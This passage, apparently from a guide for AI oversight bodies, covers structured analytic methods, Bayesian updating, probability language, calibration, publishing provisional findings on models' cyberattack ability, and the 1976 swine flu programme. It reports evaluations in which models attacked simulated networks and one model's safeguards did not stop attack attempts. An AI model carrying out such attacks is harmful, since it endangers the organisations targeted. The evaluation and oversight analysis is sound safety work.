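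Heuer also argued that the method helps groups see where they differ and makes disagreements less personal. There is little evidence on this. In one small study that Dhami and colleagues describe, nine groups of three all used a shared version of ACH, and all showed confirmation bias. The bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Because every group used the method, the study can't show whether it helped, but the difference between groups is a reason to choose team members who disagree.

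The trial, with about 25 people in each group, was too small to settle the question. The three-point difference in accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 27 points either way, so ACH could be much better or worse than it looked. Lehner and colleagues had earlier found, in a study of 24 people, that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those without analytic experience. This bias may also be rarer than the method's designers supposed, since *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* concludes that British analysts had shown little of it in earlier experiments.

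Mandel and Tetlock (2018) complain in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that intelligence agencies adopted methods like this on the word of respected insiders, without testing them. For a team with one day, the sensible compromise is to draw the table but ignore the totals, since drawing it exposes missing explanations and useless evidence.

### Appointed critics and real dissenters

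Another common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging view. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more ideas, and more original ones, than people who faced a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate could even prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. One likely reason is that people can discount an objection when they know the speaker may not believe it.

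Nemeth's team judged people's thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether they reached the right answer. Defenders of the role can also cite a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, in which groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The two results are compatible, since an appointed critic may be better than none but less useful than a real dissenter.

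Real dissent is easy to find if the members have written down their estimates first. If the group averages 42 per cent and one member wrote 20, that member sincerely disagrees and already has reasons on paper, so the chair only has to give them time to speak. If all the estimates are close together, the chair can telephone an outside specialist who is known to disagree, and appoint someone to argue the dissenting view only if that fails.

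The person drafting the finding also needs to be in the room to hear the critic's objections, or they are wasted. Davis warned that some people in government saw devil's advocacy and similar exercises as analysis for its own sake that policy officials largely ignored.

### Updating on test results with Bayes' rule

The earlier formula for warning signs is a form of Bayes' rule and applies equally to test results. The team multiplies its previous odds that the jump is real by how many times more likely the result is if the jump is real than if it is not.

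The old odds come from a base rate, meaning how often such claims have proved right. Suppose 20 earlier launches caused similar excitement and two turned out to be real jumps. The starting probability is then 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9.

Now the model completes a cyber range. The team thinks this had a 60 per cent chance of happening if the jump is real and a 10 per cent chance if it is not, so the result is six times more likely under a real jump. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. This surprises people, who tend to take "six times more likely" as near proof that the jump is real.

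A second test also gives a high score. If its faults are unrelated to those of the first, the chance of a high score might be 75 per cent with a real jump and 15 per cent without one, a ratio of 5. The odds of a real jump rise to 30 to 9, a probability of 77 per cent.

But suppose both tests used new agent software that would have raised any model's score. If the software caused the first high score, it will probably cause a second. The chance of a second high score without a real jump might then be 50 per cent instead of 15, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The odds of a real jump are then only 9 to 9, a probability of 50 per cent. The team has done the same amount of testing in both cases, but here it learns much less from the second test.

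People will argue about the starting probability, so the chair should work the sum with more than one.

| Starting probability | After the first result | After a second, independent result | After a second result with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 61% | 32% |
| 10% | 40% | 77% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% | 88% | 69% |

If a minister will act at 10 per cent, every estimate after the first result is high enough and the team can stop arguing. If the minister is considering drastic action and wants at least 60 per cent, it is most useful to find out whether the two tests share a flaw. The team could probably do that in an afternoon by running an older model with the new software.

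Failures are also evidence, though usually weaker evidence than successes. Suppose that after the first success the model fails a harder range with a small budget. If this failure had a 70 per cent chance of happening with a real jump and a 95 per cent chance without one, the probability that the jump is real drops only from 40 to 33 per cent.

The ratios are guesses, but writing one as "six" makes it look like a measurement. Two members should choose the ratios separately before comparing them. If one says 2 and the other 20, they should discuss what else could have produced the result.

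Bayes' rule also shows when averaging the members' estimates is a mistake. Suppose three people each start at 10 per cent, each see a result that is six times as likely if the jump is real as if it is not, and each arrive at 40 per cent. If they all saw the same result, the group's estimate should be 40 per cent. If they saw three independent results, the odds are 216 to 9 and the estimate should be 96 per cent, but averaging would still give 40 per cent. The chair therefore has to ask which results each member saw before combining their estimates.

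### Probability words and confidence

Many officials prefer to express probabilities in words rather than numbers, and words can mislead badly. Before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners gave it about a 30 per cent chance of success, which their report to President Kennedy called "a fair chance". Kennedy took the phrase as favourable, although General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said the planners had expected readers to take it as "not too good".

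In 1951 Sherman Kent's office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent, who later defended the 1962 Cuba estimate, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent. In 1964 he proposed a fixed scale that matched such phrases to numerical odds, and the current American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), has a similar one.

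| Kent's term (1964) | Kent's range | ICD 203 term | ICD 203 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| | | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| | | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

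A fixed scale prevents the worst misunderstandings, but "likely" still covers 55 to 80 per cent. A minister whose threshold is 60 per cent cannot tell from the word alone whether the estimate meets it. The simplest solution is to give both the word and the number, as in "likely (about 75 per cent)". "Could" and "might" should not appear in the main judgment, because they are true of almost anything.

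ICD 203 also tells analysts to keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is the probability that the claim is true, while confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind that probability are. A team that has run no tests and a team whose 40 tests gave mixed results might both estimate 50 per cent, but the first team's estimate is more likely to change greatly by tomorrow.

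The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers confuse "high confidence" with "very likely". An analyst could therefore write: "It is likely (about 75 per cent) that this model can attack a small company's network without help. Our confidence is low, because both tests used the same software." Giving the reason is more useful than the label because it helps the reader see what to ask for next.

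### How well calibrated officials and analysts are

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 90 per cent likely are true nine times out of ten. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested this on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the probability that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

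Statements that these officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but more so about statements they thought likely. The bias was much the same whether they used words or numbers, so a scale like the one in ICD 203 will not correct it.

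Friedman scored each estimate by the squared difference between the probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 per cent of officials scored worse than 0.25. They had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed that advantage.

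Friedman also gave a random group of officials about a page on this bias to read before they began, which took them two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 scored by those who had not read it. That is a worthwhile improvement for two minutes of reading, though even this group would have done better by always answering 50 per cent.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made in its reports over about six years. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts had given events that happened a probability above 50 per cent, or events that didn't happen a probability below it. They were underconfident, especially on the harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that replacing 75 per cent with 90, 25 per cent with 10, and so on would have cut the typical gap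 between forecast and reality from 12.7 to 4.6 points. They derived and tested this correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

Those figures leave out forecasts whose outcome was unclear, and about 16 per cent that had no number because the analysts used words like "could" or "might". Counting either group as uncertain made the scores somewhat worse but still good. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 2,013 forecasts made in words, again found good calibration and underconfidence, and no sign that the results were good mainly because the topics were easy.

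The two sets of results differ partly because Friedman measured quick intuitions on a wide range of subjects, while the Canadian analysts wrote considered reports on subjects they followed professionally. A hurried AI assessment falls between the two, probably closer to the judgments of Friedman's officials. The assessors may know the subject well, but they have little time and almost no record of past judgments to learn from. Friedman cites a study of 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, another technical and secretive subject, in which analysts were overconfident at first and improved over the years.

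An AI team should not apply the Canadian correction, which would make its estimates more extreme. Until the team has a track record of its own, its members should read Friedman's two-minute lesson before making their first private estimates. The team should also ask each member for the probability that the model does *not* represent a jump, since Dhami and colleagues cite evidence that spelling out the opposite makes probability estimates more accurate.

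### The least challenge a hurried review should keep

If the team has less than a day, it can drop the table of competing hypotheses, the second round of discussion and the appointed critic. The remaining steps take about an hour and a half and still provide a useful amount of challenge.

Each person first takes ten minutes to make a private estimate. The person whose estimate is furthest from the middle then gets fifteen minutes to explain it without interruption, and the others must each name a piece of evidence that would move them to that number. Anyone who can't think of one has probably stopped considering other answers.

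Next, the members imagine that the decisive test had gone the other way and ask whether they would have trusted the result. If they would have blamed a failure on a faulty tool, they should also check the tool after a success. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which a similar exercise made people less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked.

Three people who did not write the draft should then read it separately, which takes half an hour if they do it at the same time. The choice of three readers comes from work by Marcoci and colleagues, summarised in the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. They asked people to rate intelligence reports against the official American standards and found that single raters were unreliable, while groups of three or more were reliable enough. The raters judged the reports' quality, so approval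 from three readers does not show that a finding is true.

Everyone should know from the start that an outsider will ask them to explain their reasoning. Accountability removed the effect of fatigue on the examination students, and arranging it takes only a phone call. But it may help less when there is no time at all. Kruglanski and Freund expected time pressure to matter most among people who feared evaluation, presumably because they would otherwise have used the extra time to think again.

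Any remaining dissent goes into the file in the dissenter's own words, with a number, and the lead assessor writes a sentence or two in answer. Recording an objection is not enough, as the junior officer's report in Israel in 1973 and the agencies' objections over Iraq showed. The dissenter should also be able to speak to the decision-maker for five minutes without needing the lead assessor's permission.

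If the team has only ten minutes, it should spend them on the private estimates. Members can read a transcript or check a tool again next week, but once the most senior person has spoken, nobody can find out what the others would have thought.

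## Publishing a provisional finding, acting on it and revising it

When the assessors have agreed on a probability and filed any dissent, they have to explain the result to people who did not take part in the assessment, most of whom will spend a few minutes reading it. One page is about the right length. Because the evidence is incomplete, the page should present the finding as provisional, state its limits and give the date of the next revision.

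### What the page should contain

Here is an invented finding about an invented model, Heron 2.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Status | Provisional finding, 14 May, 17:00 |
| Question | Can people without expert skills use Heron 2 to take over small company networks that earlier public models cannot? |
| Answer | Likely (about 75 per cent). Heron 2 took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, so it is at least capable of attacking a small, undefended network once someone has given it a way in. |
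| Confidence | Low. Nearly all the evidence comes from one cyber range, and experts set up the runs. |
| Tested | Ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the same runs with the two best earlier models, which never finished. Two people read the records of all three successes. |
| Not tested | Networks with active defenders, larger budgets, novice users, and dangers other than cyberattacks |
| Dissent | One of five assessors puts the probability at 40 per cent, because the range resembles exercises that are available online. |
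| What would change the answer | Above 90 per cent if Heron 2 also finishes our unpublished range; below 50 per cent if an earlier model finishes the first range with the new agent software |
| Next review | 21 May, 17:00, or within 24 hours of either result |

The answer states as fact that Heron 2 finished three runs. It gives a probability that unskilled people could do as well using Heron 2, because that is an inference.

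Assessors should list what they did not test, even if they are tempted to leave it out. If they don't mention biology, readers may assume that the biology results were reassuring. Before the next result arrives, the assessors should also write down what would change their finding, because afterwards they will be tempted to explain the result away. Advice to the minister belongs in a separate document, so that people can reject the advice and still accept the finding.

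In April 2026, AISI wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own. The model was still making progress when its token budget ran out, so AISI had good reason to think it could do more. AISI added that it could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Without those phrases, a reader might take "small, weakly defended" as the limit of the model's ability, when it was only the limit of the test. The July assessment of Kimi K3 used almost the same sentence but left out "at least", although K3's result was also a lower bound on its ability.

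A report that gives a lower bound on a model's capability also needs to include the conditions under which it was observed. In both cases, someone had directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. A reader who doesn't know this may think the model picks its own targets.

### What happens to caveats after publication

UK AISI and CAISI put "preliminary" in the title of their Kimi K3 assessment and explained its limits in the text. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then summarised the assessment in a post, writing that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and that the United States leads because it is home to the greatest innovators the world has known.

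The first claim was accurate, but the tests provided no evidence for or against the second. Lutnick also left out that the results were preliminary, that K3 had completed an attack on a simulated company network, that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying, and that anyone would be able to download it within days. A hospital's security chief who read only the post would have seen no reason to hurry.

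News coverage also emphasised the gap between K3 and American models. The headline and opening paragraph of Shen's report the next day said that K3 was far behind its American rivals, and neither mentioned that the finding was preliminary.

The agencies' opening summary compares K3 with other models and covers its safeguards, but it omits the completed attack, which appears only near the end. A politician or reporter in a hurry will quote the summary, so it should include the attack, which is the result that matters most to defenders.

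Assessors can also write the sentence they expect people to quote and put the main caveat inside it. For K3, it might have read: "In early tests, K3 trailed the best American models but took over a weakly defended simulated network once in ten attempts." Before publishing, they can give a colleague one minute to read the draft and ask for a headline. If the headline is misleading, they can rewrite the draft.

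### Publishing early without helping attackers

Publishing a finding early gives defenders time to prepare, but criminals may also learn from it which model to use and how. The two groups mostly need different information. Defenders need to know what kind of target is at risk and what to fix, while attackers would gain most from working prompts, exploit code and the names of unpatched flaws.

AISI's April report on Mythos Preview kept to the first kind. AISI described the simulated network in general terms and gave the model's success rate and token budget. It then advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep thorough logs. It did not publish the steps of a successful attack.

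Other details are harder to classify. The agencies disclosed that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, which told criminals that they might not need a jailbreak. But a criminal could have learned that in minutes by trying, and companies deciding whether to let their staff use K3 needed to know. Assessors can ask how much effort a detail would save an attacker and how much harm it would help defenders avoid.

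Withholding details makes a finding harder to check. The assessors can reduce this problem by giving the full version to a second oversight body, which states whether the public page is a fair summary. The assessors should say on the page that they have withheld details and when they expect to release them, for instance 30 days after the developer of the flawed software issues a patch.

### The threshold for acting

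A minister who receives the finding can apply the same threshold rule as before, with F as the cost of acting on a false alarm, M as the loss that acting would prevent and p as the probability of danger, and act when

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If F is 10 and M is 90, the threshold is 10 per cent. The Heron 2 assessors' estimate of 75 per cent and the dissenter's 40 per cent are both far above it, so the minister can act without waiting for them to agree.

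A milder measure that costs 2 and works equally well lowers the threshold to 2 ÷ 92, or about 2 per cent. Looking for such a measure may be a better use of an hour than arguing about whether p is 8 or 12 per cent.

Milder measures usually prevent less harm, though. If the one that costs 2 prevents a loss of only 30, its threshold rises to about 6 per cent. The expected benefit of any measure is p × M − (1 − p) × F:

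| Probability of danger | Strong measure (F = 10, M = 90) | Mild measure (F = 2, M = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5.0 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 30.0 | 10.8 |

The mild measure is better between about 6 and 12 per cent, and the strong one is better above that. Passing the threshold for a measure therefore means only that it is better than doing nothing, and another measure may be better still.

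The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. At a probability of 15 per cent, the strong measure has an expected benefit of 5. Suppose a two-day test would settle the question, and acting two days late would still prevent nine-tenths of the loss. Waiting then has an expected benefit of about 12 (0.15 × 81), because the minister avoids acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better only if the delay would reduce the benefit by more than about 63 per cent.

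Some effects are hard to include in the calculation. For example, a developer that loses a product after reporting a problem may report less next time. The people who bear F may not be the ones who would suffer M, and adding the two together does not make a measure fair or lawful. If someone claims that M is enormous, the threshold falls almost to zero and any rumour would justify drastic action. Officials should therefore require some minimum evidence, such as a result that a second team has reproduced, before they apply the rule.

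### Interim measures, from easiest to hardest to undo

The order below is a rough judgment, and details such as the length of a delay could change it.

| Measure | How officials or the developer undo it | What they can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders and advise them to patch | They issue an all-clear | Staff time |
| Lower the model's usage limits and watch for misuse | The developer changes a setting | A few days of heavy use |
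| Tighten the model's filters | The developer restores the old filters | Legitimate work that the model refused to do |
| Delay a release by a week or two | They let it go ahead | The lost time |
| Limit the model to approved users | They reopen access | Customers who have gone elsewhere |
| Withdraw a model that people already rely on | The developer switches it back on | Disrupted work, and confidence in the service |
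| Publicly accuse a company or a foreign government | They publish a retraction, which fewer people will read | Reputations and diplomatic relations |

A minister can take several of the first measures on the same afternoon. Each one should have an end date, so that somebody has to decide to keep it. Even a severe measure may be reversible. Officials eased the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models in stages, but they could do so only because Anthropic controlled the copies that the public used.

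After a developer publishes a model's weights, the main measure left is to warn defenders. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to run the model, but anyone with enough hardware of their own could still run it.

Suppose that delaying a release for two weeks would cost 3. If the developer runs the model only on its own servers, it can correct a mistake a week after release, so the delay might prevent a loss of only 9, and the threshold is 25 per cent. If the developer is instead about to publish the weights of an equally dangerous model, and the delay would give defenders time to prevent a loss of 90, the threshold is about 3 per cent.

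That argument depends on someone using the two weeks to patch systems, because a delay prevents very little if hospitals are still unpatched when it ends. Delay may also do more harm than it appears to, since defenders use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its own break-in. A foreign developer may also refuse to delay.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In 1976, the US government acted on a hurried warning about swine flu with a single, very large decision. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary the following year, asked two Harvard professors to find out what had happened. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), reconstructs the events from official files and interviews.

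Early in 1976, a flu virus usually found in pigs infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Thirteen were known to have fallen ill and one died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had been infected. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) searched for other outbreaks and found none anywhere in the world.

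On 10 March, a committee of outside experts met at the CDC. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not discuss these numbers. Three days later, the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo warning of "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans". His statement left out the experts' uncertainty, only five days after they met and before the public had heard about the plan.

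Neustadt and Fineberg add that some experts may have used the same figure for the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be severe. If each chance was 2 per cent, multiplying them gives 1 in 2,500.

Sencer presented the choice as "go or no go", with two weeks to decide. That deadline applied to making the vaccine, because manufacturers grew it in eggs and had to secure their supply, but not to vaccinating people. One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked when they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

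The CDC's staff had a serious argument against storing the vaccine. It took two weeks to work, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Sceptics later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak. Nobody could know whether that would have been fast enough, but it was a question to settle before choosing between the two plans.

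President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. In July he asked his senior health official, Theodore Cooper, whether anything had changed. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were falling every week, but treating the probability as unknown left Cooper with no estimate to lower.

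If the officials had put a number on the chance of a pandemic, they could have updated it. Suppose they had started at 10 per cent, and judged that five months without another case had a 40 per cent chance of happening if a pandemic was coming and a 98 per cent chance if it was not. By July their estimate would have fallen to about 4 per cent.

Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people died shortly after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Tests cleared the vaccine. CDC staff had expected such coincidences, since 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day. They had not warned the public, partly because they feared that fewer people would get vaccinated. An AI oversight body can avoid this mistake by saying in its finding that people will probably blame the new model for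 some break-ins it had nothing to do with.

In late November, doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among people who had been vaccinated. Early figures suggested that vaccination made the condition 11 times as likely, although the risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death about 1 in 2 million. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated against a pandemic that did not occur.

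The CDC lost some of its standing. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that it had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, and that now "CDC's lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. They thought the effect on the general public was small, but admitted that nobody had good information about it.

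Sencer, whom Califano replaced, later defended the programme. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and Millar argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. The threshold rule partly supports this. At 1 death in 2 million, vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100. If the vaccine would have saved 20,000 lives in a pandemic, the threshold was about 0.5 per cent, counting only deaths. The experts' lowest guess for the chance of a pandemic was well above that.

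However, that calculation compares vaccinating everyone only with doing nothing, and the government could also have stored the vaccine. Sencer and Millar themselves accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. They also think that launching the programme as a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop. Their claim that the CDC played down the comparison with 1918 is less convincing, because Sencer's memo gave that pandemic's death toll in its second numbered fact.

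### Revising the finding

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded that health officials who must decide on very limited data should set dates for formal review. Sencer objected that officials had reviewed the programme three times. Neustadt and Fineberg reply in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, that reviewers also need a written list of the assumptions behind the decision. The 1976 plan assumed, among other things, that one dose per person would be enough and that the manufacturers would not need a new liability law. Both assumptions proved wrong, since children needed two doses and manufacturers held back the vaccine until Congress passed a liability law.

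Neustadt and Fineberg would also have made mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Mengesha (2026) proposes something similar for AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would file dated plans in a registry, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies might lose a deposit if they ignored their own triggers. Mengesha expects resistance because companies like to keep their options open. Building such a registry would take time, but an oversight body can add triggers to its own findings immediately.

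For a new model, a sensible schedule would include a review after a week, another when the weights become public and a third after a few months. The assessors should publish something each time, even if it is only "no change", because otherwise readers can't tell whether anyone has looked.

A provisional finding also needs a public record of changes. UK AISI and CAISI released the K3 assessment at 08:00 Washington time on 23 July, and the page's metadata show an edit at 13:27 the same day, well before the 12 August update. The edit may have fixed a typo, but someone who had acted on the morning version couldn't tell. A good record gives the date of each change, the old and new wording, and the reason, and keeps earlier versions online.

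Assessors should word each finding so that somebody can later mark it right or wrong. Checking whether slower, more thorough tests confirmed the finding's claim about the model is a better test than checking whether harm occurred. If a warning leads hospitals to patch their software in time, it may look like a false alarm because no harm followed.

The squared-error score, where lower is better, works well here. If the Heron 2 finding turns out to be right, the estimate of 75 per cent scores 0.06 and the dissenter's 40 per cent scores 0.36. If it is wrong, they score 0.56 and 0.16. Over many findings, the averages show whose estimates deserve more weight. The body should score first findings separately from revisions so that late corrections do not hide early errors.

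An assessment body needs years to build a useful track record. Even if it is perfectly calibrated and gives each of ten findings a probability of 80 per cent, there is about a 12 per cent chance that six or fewer will prove right.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Tornado warnings are useful for studying this effect because forecasters issue many and most are false alarms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) put the share of false alarms at 74 per cent over five years in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. Much of the earlier research they review, on hurricanes and floods as well as tornadoes, found that false alarms did not make people less responsive.

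Some newer studies disagree. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* uses regional differences in false alarms to test for an effect on casualties since 1986. According to Trainor and colleagues, earlier work by Simmons and Sutter using the same approach found that a high false-alarm ratio made deaths and injuries 29 to 40 per cent more likely. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) link both kinds of error to lower trust in forecasters, and lower trust to what people say they would do in future. A body that raises its threshold for warning to protect its reputation may therefore lose trust by missing events instead.

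Trainor and colleagues asked people, within a month of a real warning, what they had done. A county's false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. If people had not noticed the difference in ratios between counties, something else about those counties may explain their behaviour. Surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States found that those who thought false alarms were more common were *more* likely to take shelter.

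Security staff may respond to AI warnings more like the operators of industrial alarm systems than like the public responding to tornado warnings. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reviews research that found these operators react more slowly and less often after frequent false alarms. Security staff also receive many other alerts each day, so an oversight body should probably assume that its false alarms will weaken their response to later warnings to some extent.

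F should include that cost. If this raises F from 10 to 15 and M is still 90, the threshold rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. Most of the body's alarms will still be false, and it should say so in advance. If a minister acts on 100 warnings that each have a 15 per cent chance of being right, about 85 will be false alarms, even if the assessors have done their job well.

The US National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. An AI oversight body issues far fewer warnings, so it can close each one with a short notice to everyone who received it, explaining what later tests found and which precautions they can drop.
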